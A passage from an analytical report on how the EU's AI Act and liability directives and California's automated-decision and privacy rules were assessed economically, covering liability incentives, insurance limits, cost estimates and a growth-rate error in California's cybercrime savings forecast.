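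Staff did discuss severe harm, but in different terms. In the section on safety, they gave the example of software that automatically manages critical utilities, "with severe safety consequences". They did not estimate how likely a failure was or how many people it could hurt. They also warned that an autonomous system may cause harm if its designers define its task badly, a mechanism that worries researchers who study catastrophic risk. Their example was an industrial robot that maximises the pace of work and accidentally injures someone. Staff mentioned models with billions of parameters only in a passage on competitiveness, where they argued that companies must scale up to keep pace.

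The Commission's method for identifying high-risk systems could in principle cover catastrophic risks. For systems other than safety components of products that already need outside assessment, staff proposed ten criteria, including how severe the harm would be, how many people it could affect and whether it could be reversed. "Significant concerns" that a system might cause harm counted even if it had not yet caused any. But staff applied the criteria to particular uses of AI, starting from a list of 132 in a draft report by international standards bodies, and each high-risk system would then need certification for a specific purpose. A general model that can help write an essay or design a pathogen has no single purpose to assess, and lawmakers added duties for such models only later. The Commission also excluded AI for exclusively military purposes from the law, which left out the question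 of whether autonomous weapons could cause mass deaths.

Under the four treatments used here, the main text counts as omitting catastrophic risk. It mentions ordinary accidents and violations of rights but puts no value on them. The example of critical utilities is weak support for a higher classification. It could be read generously as a large-scale harm, since a long power failure could kill many people, but a warning of severe consequences could equally describe a local accident.

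The Commission's plan for judging the law's success has a similar gap. Staff proposed to count serious incidents and breaches of fundamental rights, in total and as a share of the AI systems in use. These counts could show whether common failures were becoming rarer. They would be little use for a disaster with a yearly chance of one in 1,000, because the count of such disasters would almost certainly be zero in the first few years whether or not the law had reduced the risk.

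### Why the growth figures do not measure avoided harm

In the main text, Commission staff cited a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add €2.7 trillion, or 20%, to Europe's economic output by 2030. They also cited an estimate by the European Parliament's research service that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion in GDP and 4.6 million jobs by the same year. A reader could easily mistake the second figure for a total of the Act's benefits, which the assessment does not give.

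The Parliament's estimate compares a common framework with separate national ones, so it measures what businesses gain from a single set of rules. The Commission calculated its compliance costs against a different baseline, in which countries pass no AI laws of their own. Subtracting those costs from the €294.9 billion would therefore not give a meaningful net benefit. The Parliament's estimate also predates the Commission's proposal and concerns a different framework, so it cannot show whether option 3+ is better than option 3 or option 4.

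GDP is a poor measure of harm. Sales of software that unlawfully rejects women for jobs can add to GDP, and so can repairs after an accident. A death reduces GDP only by what the person would have produced, which for a pensioner may be nothing. Faster adoption of AI could raise both GDP and the number of accidents.

McKinsey's €2.7 trillion is an estimate of the value of AI, and only the part that comes from adoption caused by the law would count as the law's benefit. If greater trust raised that value by 1%, the gain would be €27 billion, but compliance costs could also lower it by the same amount. Commission staff had some evidence that mistrust can hurt sales. In March 2020 a market research firm forecast that the facial recognition market would grow by 14.5% a year. By June, after complaints of discrimination, IBM had stopped selling the technology, and Amazon and Microsoft had suspended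 sales to the police. This supports the argument that businesses can benefit from rules people trust, but it does not show how much the AI Act would increase adoption. The Commission was right to leave both growth figures out of its benefits table.

### Pricing rights and pricing deaths

The European Commission refused to put a monetary value on rights, and it came closest to defending that refusal in a passage on competitiveness. It gave the hypothetical example of recruitment software that would be profitable only if its maker did not have to prevent it from discriminating against women. In such a case, the Commission wrote, the right to equal treatment prevails over the lost business.

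This is a strong position. EU law already bans such discrimination, and a cost-benefit test would reopen the question of whether women deserve protection when it is expensive. The usual method of valuation, measuring what people would pay, also suits rights badly. Poorer people would offer less to avoid unlawful surveillance, so their privacy would appear to be worth less. When costs and benefits are added up, small savings for many employers could outweigh a serious wrong to a few applicants.

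The Commission still had to make trade-offs, even though it refused to put a price on rights. Staff accepted that option 4 might protect all the rights they examined better than option 3, but rejected it as disproportionate. They could defend this without referring to money, because a burden on every AI system would restrict the freedom to conduct a business, which is also a right, and could discourage useful tools such as software that detects bias. That defence still requires a judgement about how much protection to give up, and the assessment gives readers no way to check that judgement.

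The case against assigning monetary values is much weaker for physical harm. If officials valued each expected death avoided at €10 million, the narrower law's highest cost, about €600 million a year including verification, would be matched by avoiding 60 expected deaths a year. Cutting the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people by 0.06 percentage points would be enough to do that. Nobody in 2021 could have said with confidence whether the law would achieve this, but officials could at least have debated the numbers.

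Pricing deaths would not cover every catastrophe. If a government used AI surveillance to end free elections, the harm could be immense even if nobody died, and it would mostly be to rights. The division between rights and safety is also imperfect because life is itself a fundamental right under the EU's Charter. Even so, the Commission could have split the first row of its table in two, marking rights "Not quantifiable" and safety "Not directly quantifiable". Ministers would then have known that better data could produce a figure for safety.

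## Assessments of the EU's AI liability and product liability proposals

The AI Act sets out what a company must do before it sells a high-risk system, while liability rules determine who pays if the system harms somebody. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had asked how the two would fit together. On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on liability, each with its own impact assessment. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue under national law. The other revised the Product Liability Directive, which since 1985 has made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products.

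### Who pays, and why that can prevent harm

Someone who sues over an accident normally has to prove the damage, the defendant's fault, and a causal link between them. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove fault. Almost all EU countries apply it to cars, so an injured pedestrian can claim from the owner even if nobody drove carelessly. Product liability is strict too, but the victim must prove that the product was defective.

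If a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg and its operator pays €20,000 in compensation, the operator loses what the pedestrian gains, but the injury remains. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) on the AI Liability Directive therefore treated compensation as a redistribution that cancels out across society. Liability reduces harm only if the prospect of paying makes the operator more careful, for example by fitting a better sensor. Its advantage over a safety rule is that it lets the operator choose the precaution, and the operator usually knows the robot better than officials do.

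Commission staff expected the law to make AI systems safer but did not quantify this benefit. The "Safer AI systems" row in their table of benefits gives no amount. They also wrote that no estimates were available for the law's other main purpose, compensating people who would otherwise get nothing. Most of the AI systems in question were not yet on the market, and staff knew of no court cases or statistics on the damage. Their figures cover sales, legal costs and insurance premiums.

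### Easier proof or strict liability

An AI system can make fault very hard to prove. If an autonomous cleaning robot runs into a passer-by, the cause might be a dirty sensor, poor training data, a missed update or a supervisor who ignored a warning. The victim may be unable to tell which.

Option 1 would have helped victims in three ways. A court could order the company to disclose records that the AI Act already required it to keep, and could presume the facts against it if it refused. The court would presume that the company's breach of a relevant AI Act rule caused the damage if the victim proved the breach. The victim would also not have to explain how the system turned a human mistake into a harmful output. The company could rebut each presumption, for example by proving that somebody had pushed the robot.

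Option 2 added strict liability for professional operators of a short list of dangerous systems, such as autonomous drones, possibly with compulsory insurance. Option 3 combined option 1 with a later review of whether strict liability and compulsory insurance were necessary.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3, at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's saving on technical experts, per case | €2,000 | €2,500 | €2,000 |
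| Added cost to the defendant, per case | €200–1,600 | €100–1,500 | €200–1,600 |
| Added liability premiums, per year | €5–16 million | €9–27 million, or €12–38 million with compulsory insurance | €5–16 million |
| Score out of 30 | 24 | 21 | 24 |

The European Commission chose option 3. It tied with option 1 on points but went some way towards meeting the European Parliament's October 2020 resolution, which requested strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk AI. Option 2 lost one point each on legal certainty, coherence and proportionality, mainly because staff thought it was too early to define which systems belonged on the list.

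### Where the figures came from

The estimate of legal costs started from a survey in which lawyers in 13 member states and the UK estimated what a victim would pay technical experts in a case involving AI and in a similar case without it. Their figures for AI cases ranged from €400 in Slovakia to as much as €75,000 in France, and on average AI added €4,149. Staff assumed that option 1 would save the victim half of this added cost, and that defendants would have to spend 10–80% of the amount saved.

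This estimate probably understates how much victims would benefit. It leaves out lawyers' fees, which in Austria were €6,500 to €58,000 higher in cases involving AI. The Commission acknowledged that it also leaves out people who would never have sued under the old rules because they saw no chance of winning. Nobody could estimate the number of cases, so there is no annual total.

The estimate of market growth began with the part of the AI market exposed to uncertain or differing liability rules. The consultancy Deloitte estimated its size by combining the share of companies that saw liability as an obstacle with AI's potential to cause harm in each sector. The result for 2025 was €10.2–21.3 billion, about a third of the AI investment the Commission had assumed for the AI Act. Commission staff then assumed that the directive would increase this exposed part of the market by 5%, or €500 million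 to €1.1 billion.

The weak point is the 5% figure, which came from Deloitte's estimate that reform would raise the affected cross-border trade in six kinds of product, including autonomous vehicles and robotic lawnmowers, by 5–7%. The Commission applied the percentage to domestic sales too, although companies trading across borders gain the most from a single set of rules. Deloitte had also assumed strict liability for some products, a measure that option 3 postponed. Commission staff replied that most of the gain came from legal certainty and consumer trust, which easing the burden of proof would also provide. That is plausible, but they still credited option 3 with growth that Deloitte had estimated for options that included strict liability.

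The premium estimate also started from the size of the AI market. Insurers collected €42 billion in general liability premiums across Europe in 2019, and staff estimated AI's share of that total.

| Step | Low estimate, € million | High estimate, € million |
|---|---|---|
| Give AI the same share of premiums as its share of the economy | 10.7 | 32.2 |
| Double it, because insurers lack data on AI | 21.3 | 64.4 |
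| Keep the third that the directive could affect | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| Assume that easier proof raises premiums by 15% | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Multiply by five for growth to 2025 | 5.35 | 16.1 |

The European Commission gave AI's share of the EU economy as 0.002–0.007%, but dividing its own market figures by its €14 trillion figure for the whole economy gives 0.025–0.077%. The error does not affect the result, because the amounts in euros roughly match the correct shares. The assumed 15% rise in premiums matters more, since staff chose it by judgement. But even if making liability easier to prove doubled the affected premiums, the increase would total only €36–107 million a year.

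Commission staff concluded that the gains were likely to outweigh the costs. Extra sales overstate the net benefit, because companies spend much of the revenue on making the product. Still, a net gain of just 2% of the added sales would cover the estimated rise in premiums. The conclusion is therefore fairly robust for ordinary accidents, provided that the directive raises sales at all.

The Commission's research centre estimated a net gain for one product, robotic vacuum cleaners, of €30–54 million for buyers, sellers and injured third parties combined. It modelled how legal certainty would affect supply and how trust would affect demand. Robotic vacuum cleaners are a reasonable test of the method because sales data exist, but they are a poor guide to products that could cause severe harm.

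### The revised Product Liability Directive

Under the 1985 directive, a software company was not liable as a producer, and a manufacturer was not liable for defects that appeared after the sale. The revised directive makes software producers, including producers of AI, strictly liable for defects. A manufacturer that controls a product's safety through updates can no longer escape liability for a defect that becomes discoverable while it has that control. Harta and Mazzone explain in *Product Liability* that damage now includes lost or corrupted data and harm to psychological health.

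The revision also makes claims easier to prove. Of the claims that are rejected, 53% fail because the claimant cannot prove the defect or its link to the damage. For complex products, the Commission proposed disclosure duties and rebuttable presumptions similar to those in the AI Liability Directive. More victims should therefore receive compensation, but Harta and Mazzone warn that easier claims could raise insurance premiums and product prices.

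However, premiums may change differently for producers and operators. If an operator's insurer pays the victim of a robot accident and then finds that faulty software was to blame, the revised directive makes it easier for the insurer to recover the money from the software's producer. The European Commission expected this to help keep operators' premiums low, but the producer's insurer would then bear the loss. Part of any increase in producers' premiums would therefore be a cost shifted from operators rather than a new cost to the economy.

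The Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the European Commission's assessment of the product directive a "positive with reservations" opinion. ECIPE (2023), a Brussels think tank, argued that the Commission had not sufficiently accounted for the proposed changes and that they would increase legal uncertainty for companies selling technology-intensive goods. Extending strict liability to software raises hard questions, such as when a program that changes every week counts as defective. But leaving software out also created uncertainty, because a victim might have a claim over a faulty brake but none over the faulty program that controlled it.

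### The Parliament's complementary assessment

Lawmakers suspended work on the AI Liability Directive until they had adopted the AI Act. The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee then asked for a second assessment, which the Parliament's research service published on 19 September 2024, according to MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who wrote the second assessment, was independent of the department that had written the proposal.

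Hacker (2024) criticised the Commission for not fully exploring the options and for an abridged cost-benefit analysis, particularly of strict liability. The Commission's figures support the second criticism. The premium costs of its options differ mainly because it assumed increases of 15%, 25% and 35%, and it did not separately estimate the growth that strict liability itself would bring. These figures therefore do not show whether postponing strict liability saved more than it cost.

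Hacker proposed a framework that combines fault-based and strict liability. He recommended replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability, which would apply directly instead of through each country's own law and so do more to prevent 27 different versions of the rules. He also wanted the rules to cover general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems. The Commission's proposal covered general-purpose models only in part. It would have helped claimants prove how any kind of AI system produced its output, but its disclosure duty applied only to systems that the AI Act classed as high-risk.

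By then, many governments doubted that they needed the AI Liability Directive, since the revised product directive already covered software. LexBlog (2024) reports that the complementary assessment nonetheless found that the AI Liability Directive was needed. One reason to agree is that the product directive compensates only natural persons. A company that loses data or production because of another firm's faulty AI must rely on a contract or on national fault rules, under which the burden of proof varies by country.

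The governments' doubts about the AI Liability Directive prevailed, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. An update to Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive* confirms the withdrawal. The product liability directive became law. The European Parliament passed *Liability for defective products* (2024), its first-reading resolution on the directive, on 12 March 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, and the 1985 rules continue to apply to older products.

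### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

A company cannot pay more than it has. If an AI firm with €1 billion in assets causes €50 billion of damage, its victims can recover at most €1 billion from it, or 2% of their losses. This affects the firm's decisions long before any accident. In general, ignoring insurance for now:

Expected liability = chance of the accident × chance that victims win × the smaller of damage and assets

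Suppose the yearly chance of the accident is one in 1,000 and the victims are certain to win. The expected damage is €50 million a year, but the firm's expected liability is only €1 million. A safety measure that costs €10 million a year and halves the chance of the accident would be worth buying for society, because it would reduce expected damage by €25 million a year. But it would reduce the firm's expected liability by only €0.5 million a year, so a firm that looked only at its liability would not buy it.

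Insurance or a wealthier owner would increase the money available to pay victims. In the table, the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected loss and halves it if the firm adopts the measure.

| Money available to pay victims | Share of the damage paid | What the firm saves by adopting the measure |
|---|---|---|
| €1 billion in assets | 2% | €0.5 million a year |
| The same assets and €5 billion of insurance | 12% | €3 million a year |
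| The same assets and €19 billion of insurance | 40% | €10 million a year |
| The same assets and €49 billion of insurance | 100% | €25 million a year |

The firm breaks even on the measure only when €20 billion stands behind its liabilities.

Making claims easier to prove does little about this. If the victims' chance of winning rises from 50% to 100%, a company's expected payment for a €1 million accident rises from half the damage to all of it. For the €50 billion accident, it rises only from 1% of the damage to 2%. Strict liability has the same limit, as would Hacker's extension to general-purpose AI if the developer were small. The problem is less severe for the largest developers, which could pay far more than €1 billion. But Deloitte found that small and medium-sized firms made up around 90–95% of companies in the AI market. Managers may also take care for reasons that don't depend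 on the firm's assets, such as their reputation or fear of prosecution, but these directives don't create those reasons.

The European Commission discussed insolvency mainly as a danger to victims. It noted that the risk could be substantial with robotics start-ups and that compulsory insurance would protect the people they injured. It did not consider this risk when it claimed that liability gives companies an "effective incentive" to prevent harm, although a start-up that cannot pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it.

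Staff relied mainly on insurance to deal with large liabilities, and expected most of the companies concerned to buy it voluntarily. They wrote repeatedly that insurance would limit a company's cost to the annual premium, but this is true only for events the policy covers and only up to the maximum it pays. Staff themselves observed that insurers manage risk through exclusions and limits on coverage, which compulsory insurance would partly prevent. They also welcomed insurance because it would stop liability from discouraging companies from entering the market. But a company that pays the same premium whether or not it is careful has little financial reason to take care. To preserve that incentive, insurers must charge careless companies more, which is hard in the early years because, as staff acknowledged, insurers have little data then.

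The Commission rejected strict liability for every kind of AI early on, partly because it doubted that insurers could cover it. For the options it kept, it expected a competitive insurance market with moderate prices. Deloitte suggested that insurers could cope with the uncertainty through reinsurance, meaning insurance for insurers, and "catastrophe models" adapted to AI. Such models suit very large losses, but the premium estimate does not use one. The estimate includes neither an accident rate nor a size of loss, so the possibility of a €50 billion disaster could not have affected it. Such a loss would exceed the €42 billion that insurers collected in a year for all general liability across Europe.

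None of the options set a common cap on damages. Under option 2, the Commission would have harmonised only the grounds for excluding or reducing strict liability, such as an event beyond anyone's control, and left other details to national law. The Commission also left national law to govern contract terms that limit liability.

The 1985 directive on defective products let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, provided the cap was at least €70 million. The revised directive removes that option. If the €50 billion of damage consisted of such deaths and injuries, a country with the lowest permitted cap would have limited the firm's payment to 0.14% of the damage. Under the revised directive, the limit would be the firm's assets, which would cover 2%.

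Of the four treatments of catastrophic harm, the AI liability assessment comes closest to the one that names the harm without valuing it. Commission staff wrote that liability matters more in sectors where a failure could have "large-scale negative effects", and they proposed severity as one test for strict liability. Their examples were autonomous vehicles and drones. A single accident involving either can kill people but would rarely bankrupt a large manufacturer. The only monetary estimate they cited that included avoided accidents came from the European Parliament's research service, which suggested in 2020 that EU action on liability could be worth €498.8 billion by 2030 if fewer accidents and effects on health, the environment and users were counted. The Commission called that work inconclusive and did not apply the figure to its options, because the Parliament's researchers had not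 tied it to a defined set of rules.

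## California's economic modelling of automated decision rules

The European Commission had no data on AI accidents, so its estimates for the liability directive put no value on preventing them. A California state agency did value the prevention of harm, estimating that a package of privacy rules would cost businesses $9.7 billion over ten years and avoid $186 billion in losses. All of the avoided losses came from less cybercrime, and none from the package's rules on automated decisions.

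California voters created the Privacy Protection Agency in 2020 to enforce the state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. Under the agency's package of rules, businesses whose use of personal data posed a significant security risk would need a cybersecurity audit every year. A business would have to assess the risks to privacy before selling personal data or using it in other sensitive ways. If it used automated technology for a significant decision, such as whether to hire someone or lend them money, it would have to tell the person beforehand, explain on request how the technology worked, and in many cases let them opt out. The package also updated existing privacy rules.

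The agency estimated early on that the package's economic impact would exceed $4 billion in the first year, far over the $50 million threshold for a standardized regulatory impact assessment. Because the agency proposed the rules together, a single assessment covered them all, and savings from one rule could offset the cost of another.

### How the first-year cost reached $3.5 billion

Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, counted 52,326 California businesses that would have to comply with at least part of the package. About 24,700 had annual revenue above $28 million. The rest were smaller firms in industries that handle a lot of personal data, and the economists assumed that all of them bought, sold or shared data on at least 100,000 people or households. They acknowledged that this probably overstated the number substantially. Leaving out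 firms with fewer than five employees would cut the number of smaller firms from about 27,000 to 5,500.

| Rule | Businesses | Cost per business | First-year total | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | 25,167 | $39,375–362,500 | $2.05 billion | $308–615 million |
| Automated decisions | 13,082–52,326 | $21,874–32,810 | $835 million | $125–250 million |
| Updates to existing rules | Up to 52,326 | Varies | $369 million | None |
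| Risk assessments | 13,082–52,326 | $6,768 | $207 million | $31–62 million |

Like the Commission's staff, the economists multiplied hours by wages. They assumed that an audit would take 750 hours of staff time at $75 an hour in a firm with revenue below $100 million, and 1,250 hours of outside auditors' time at $290 an hour in a firm with revenue above $1 billion. Industry experts supplied these figures. They also estimated that 10% of the smallest firms, 20% of mid-sized firms and half of the largest already assessed their security against an established framework. The economists assumed that audits would cost those firms 30% less.

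The estimate for automated decisions was based on less evidence. Nobody knew how many businesses used such technology, so Behnke and colleagues calculated the cost if 25%, 50% or 100% of the 52,326 businesses did, then averaged the three results, which is the same as assuming about 58%. They assumed that a software developer earning $91.14 an hour would spend four to six hours a day on compliance for 60 working days. They based these hours on their own judgement of the rules, informed by what experts had told them about audits and risk assessments.

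A full risk assessment usually occupies several employees for months. The economists counted only 120 hours because, they argued, existing law already required businesses to weigh most of the risks. They valued those hours at $56.40, the average hourly wage for clerks, compliance officers and lawyers. For the two most expensive updates, which concerned tracing and confirming personal data, they assumed that 35% of businesses already complied.

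After the first year, they expected the cost of audits, risk assessments and automated decision rules to fall to between 15% and 30% of its initial level. Over ten years, the package would cost an average of $1.0 billion a year.

### Effects on the whole economy

Behnke and colleagues then put the costs and savings into a model of the Californian economy with 50 sectors. In the model, higher costs reduced profits, which reduced investment. In 2027, the $3.5 billion of compliance costs led to $31 billion less investment, $27 billion less state output and 98,000 fewer jobs than in the baseline.

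In later years, the projected losses turned into large gains. The economists attributed the reversal to savings for households and businesses as cybercrime fell. The forecast for jobs and growth therefore depended on the estimate of avoided crime, which had a much weaker basis than the estimates of hours and wages.

### How the agency valued avoided cybercrime

The economists based the estimate on losses that victims in California reported to the FBI from 2016 to 2023. They selected seven types of crime that audits and risk assessments might reduce, including fraud through hacked business email accounts, corporate data breaches, identity theft and ransomware. They then extended past trends to 2036 and made two adjustments.

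| Step | 2027 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the losses that victims would report | $2.4 billion | $105.2 billion |
| Multiply by five, on the assumption that only 20% of losses are reported | $12 billion | $526 billion |
| Assume that the rules prevent 12.6% of these losses | $1.5 billion | $66.3 billion |

The last two steps multiply the forecast by the same factor every year, so all the growth comes from the first step. Nearly all of that growth comes from business email fraud, where the economists expected losses to grow by 45% a year, and data breaches, where they expected 66%.

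Compliance costs come earlier than the savings. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary*, savings in the first four years would total about $12 billion, or 7% of the ten-year figure. The agency counted savings starting in 2027, although businesses would not have to complete their first audits until 2029.

### A mistake in the growth rate

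The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, commissioned two consultants to review the assessment. Genest and Williams (2024) found in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* that the agency's economists had miscalculated the growth rates.

Losses from business email fraud rose by 358% between 2016 and 2023. The economists divided this by eight years to get about 45% a year, then compounded that rate into the future. But at 45% a year, losses would have multiplied 13-fold over those seven years, and they actually multiplied 4.6-fold. The compound rate that fits the data is 24% a year. For data breaches, the compound rate is 30%, less than half the rate in the assessment. Over 13 years, losses multiply about 120-fold at 45% a year and about 17-fold at 24%.

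This is an arithmetic error. Using the correct rates, Genest and Williams forecast $9.2 billion of reported losses in 2036 instead of $105.2 billion. They put the resulting savings at $6.7 billion, but their forecast implies about $5.8 billion.

The correction alone does not mean that the package's costs exceed its benefits. On the agency's figures, complying with the rules would cost about $0.46 billion a year by 2036.

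| Assumptions for 2036 | Avoided losses |
|---|---|
| The agency's estimate | $66.3 billion |
| Correct growth rates | $5.8 billion |
| Correct growth rates, counting only reported losses | $1.2 billion |
| As above, with the rules preventing half as much crime | $0.6 billion |

Even in the last row, the savings in that year exceed the cost, but they would not if the rules prevented less than 5% of reported losses.

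### Would the rules prevent 12.6% of losses?

The 12.6% figure came from a 2023 IBM report on data breaches worldwide. Breaches at organisations with a high level of non-compliance with cybersecurity rules cost $5.05 million on average, 12.6% more than the overall average. Behnke and colleagues took this difference as a conservative estimate of what the new rules would save.

The comparison is a poor fit because it measures how expensive a breach is once it happens, not how many breaches an audit prevents. It also compares organisations that break existing rules with average ones, and, as Genest and Williams pointed out, adding new rules does not make anyone comply with the old ones. The assessment also assumed that every business already complied with existing law, which kept the cost estimate down. If that were true, no business could make the improvement that the 12.6% represents.

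The academic evidence is thin as well. Behnke and colleagues cited a 2018 study by Steinbart and others that linked better security to a good relationship between a company's internal auditors and its security staff, but did not measure the quality of the audits. Another study they cited, by Slapnicar and others, found that better audits were associated with more mature risk management, but according to the consultants it found no evidence of fewer successful attacks. An audit could still prevent crime by exposing a weakness that managers then fix, and the experts the economists interviewed had seen this happen. But those interviews don't support a figure as exact as 12.6%.

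The fivefold multiplier rests on an FBI finding that about 20% of the victims of one ransomware group, Hive, reported the attack. Ransomware accounted for about 1% of the losses in 2023. The 20% is also a share of victims, not of losses, and people may be less likely to report small losses.

Behnke and colleagues valued the effect of cybersecurity audits alone at $734 million in 2027. When they included risk assessments, they doubled this to $1.5 billion by crediting savings to all 52,326 businesses. Yet their cost estimate assumed that, on average, only 58% of those businesses would need to do a risk assessment. It is also hard to believe that 120 hours of mostly record-keeping would prevent as much crime at a firm as a full cybersecurity audit.

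### What the Department of Finance noticed

California's finance department reviews these assessments before an agency formally proposes its rules. In a September 2024 letter, the California Department of Finance (2024) generally agreed with the method but questioned several results.

The assessment put the effect on state tax revenue at between −0.13% and 0.3%. Finance calculated that a $6 billion gain would be 2–3% of revenue, and would be 0.3% only if the state budget were roughly $2 trillion. It also noted that state output had averaged about 16 times tax revenue, but the projected change in output reached 46 times the change in revenue by 2036. It asked why investment would fall by 5.5% in 2027, a drop the economists had called small, and then rise to nearly 36% above the baseline by 2036. It wanted more detail on which industries would lose jobs, since the assessment projected employment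 up to 126,000 lower in 2030 and 241,000 higher in 2036.

Those are good questions, and the one about investment nearly exposed the growth error, because avoided cybercrime drove investment up. But Finance did not question the crime forecast. Its letter put average savings at $18.6 billion a year, which matches the agency's ten-year total of $186 billion. The letter was less accurate on two smaller points. It put the state's ongoing cost at $66,035 a year, which covers only complaint letters and omits the $63,000 the assessment added for handling the documents businesses submit. It also gave 2036 as the year of full implementation, seven years after the agency's date.

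Correcting the growth rates would probably eliminate the job gains. The economists also modelled a weaker package, which avoided $21.4 billion of losses in 2036, and found that it did not make up for its job losses in the long run. The full package's corrected savings are only about a quarter of that amount, and its compliance costs are higher.

### Costs the assessment left out

Genest and Williams also argued that the $3.5 billion was too low. The wages excluded health insurance, pensions and payroll taxes, which add 30% or more. Raising all pay rates by 30% would add more than $1 billion to the first-year cost. But about $1 billion of the total goes to outside auditors, whose fees already cover these expenses, so correcting staff pay alone would add about $0.7 billion.

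The consultants also objected that the assessment covered only businesses with a physical presence in California. They thought including firms elsewhere that sell to Californians could add several billion dollars to the estimate. Behnke and colleagues had left those firms out because they read state law as requiring an assessment only of California businesses. But if some of those firms stop selling in the state, Californian customers will have less choice and may pay higher prices.

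For automated decisions, the assessment mainly covered the work of setting up notices and opt-outs. A lender whose customers opt out also needs people to review their applications, possibly for years. The assessment omitted this continuing cost, although the 15–30% allowance for later years may cover part of it. The consultants' larger claim is harder to support. They cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise global output by 7%, worth about $400 billion a year to California by 2036, and argued that discouraging even a small fraction of AI use would cost tens of billions. The rules would have to prevent 2.5% of that gain to cost $10 billion, and the consultants gave no evidence that notices and opt-outs would do so.

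### Lower costs and higher benefits in 2025

The agency narrowed the rules after public comment. It had planned to cover technology that substantially helped a person make a decision, but the final rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They cover significant decisions on finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The agency dropped insurance, as well as separate triggers for behavioural advertising and for training automated systems.

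In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, officials used their own knowledge and expertise to estimate that 10% of the 52,326 businesses would have to follow the automated decision rules. They also cut the estimated hours for an audit by 25% and gave every business the 30% discount for using a security framework, reasoning that existing law already requires reasonable security. The table's 2024 column splits the original ten-year total by rule, using the average of the 15–30% range for later years.

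| Rule | Ten-year cost, 2024 | Ten-year cost, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $6.20 billion | $3.44 billion |
| Automated decisions | $2.53 billion | $0.45 billion |
| Risk assessments | $0.63 billion | $0.62 billion |
| Updates to existing rules | $0.37 billion | $0.33 billion |
| Total | $9.73 billion | $4.83 billion |

The discount is doubtful, because the agency's own experts had estimated that only 10% of the smallest firms assessed their security against such a framework. If every firm did, audits would also find fewer weaknesses to fix, but the agency did not reduce the estimated benefits accordingly.

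The California Privacy Protection Agency's estimate of ten-year benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion. The agency explained that savings would keep growing once the audits were fully in place. The more direct explanation is that the ten-year period moved from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037, which removed a year worth $1.5 billion and added one worth $111 billion. That change more than accounts for the increase. At the consultants' growth rates, the savings in 2037 would be about $7 billion. The agency published replies to individual comments in two appendices, but its revised total shows that it did not adopt the consultants' correction.

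The same shift made the comparison with alternatives unreliable. On the state's standard form, the California Privacy Protection Agency listed benefits of $282 billion for the final rules and $186 billion for a stricter package. Stricter rules are unlikely to prevent $96 billion less crime. The $186 billion is the total from the 2024 estimate, which covered the earlier ten years, so the two figures appear to cover different periods. The less strict alternative was estimated to cost $7.8 billion, more than the final rules.

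The agency's board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025. The agency announced the rules' final approval on 23 September, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the automated decision requirements, and the audit requirements phase in until April 2030.

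### Automated decisions and extreme losses

Behnke and colleagues expected the rules on automated decisions to reduce discrimination in hiring, lending and housing and to give people more control over their data, but found no data from which to calculate a monetary value for these benefits. The net benefit of more than $277 billion that the agency reported for the whole package therefore includes the costs of these rules but not their benefits.

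When the agency reduced the number of businesses covered, estimated costs fell by about $2.1 billion, but the totals did not include the protection that people lost, so narrowing the rules appeared to have no downside. A break-even calculation would have been more informative for decision-makers. The revised cost of $448 million over ten years comes to about $1.14 a year for each of California's 39 million residents. If that cost estimate is right, the rules are worth having as long as they are worth more than $1.14 a year to the average resident.

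The agency showed that officials can put a value on an uncertain reduction in risk, but cybercrime is a relatively easy case because it is frequent and victims report it. Californians filed 77,271 complaints with the FBI in 2023 and reported losses of nearly $2.2 billion. Even with eight years of such data, a mistake in one formula inflated the estimated savings for 2036 more than elevenfold.

Behnke and colleagues forecast a single path for each crime, with no scenario for a rare attack that costs far more than any before it, so the assessment omits catastrophic risk. That is a reasonable choice for privacy rules. California's frontier AI bills did address catastrophic harms, but bills do not need this kind of assessment.

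The agency's method would not work for those harms anyway. Suppose an attack that would cost $1 trillion has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. Its expected cost is $1 billion a year, equal to the agency's revised estimate of the losses from all the cybercrime its rules would prevent in their first year. But there is a 99% chance that eight years of records would include no such attack, and a forecast based on those records would then show no benefit from preventing one.

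## Budget analyses and industry cost claims for California's frontier AI bills

California's legislature has passed two bills aimed at catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models, both by Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. California doesn't require economic impact studies for bills, so legislators had official estimates of what SB 53 would cost the state, but none of what it would cost AI developers. Opponents and supporters made their own claims about developers' costs, few of which were based on a calculation.

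### What an appropriations committee estimates

After policy committees judge a bill's merits, an appropriations committee considers its effect on public money. The committee's staff collect estimates from the agencies that would do the work, including how many people they would need and whether their existing budgets could cover the cost. In hearing transcripts on the news site CalMatters, Senator Anthony Portantino, chairing the committee, tells witnesses to discuss only a bill's fiscal effects and not to reargue the policy.

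A state budget analysis excludes what a developer spends on safety tests. It also excludes most of the benefit of avoiding a disaster, since deaths and ruined buildings are not entries in a state budget. The state would still have to pay for the emergency response to a disaster and would lose tax revenue. Staff could in principle count a lower chance of those losses as a saving, but they would need a probability, and no agency had one.

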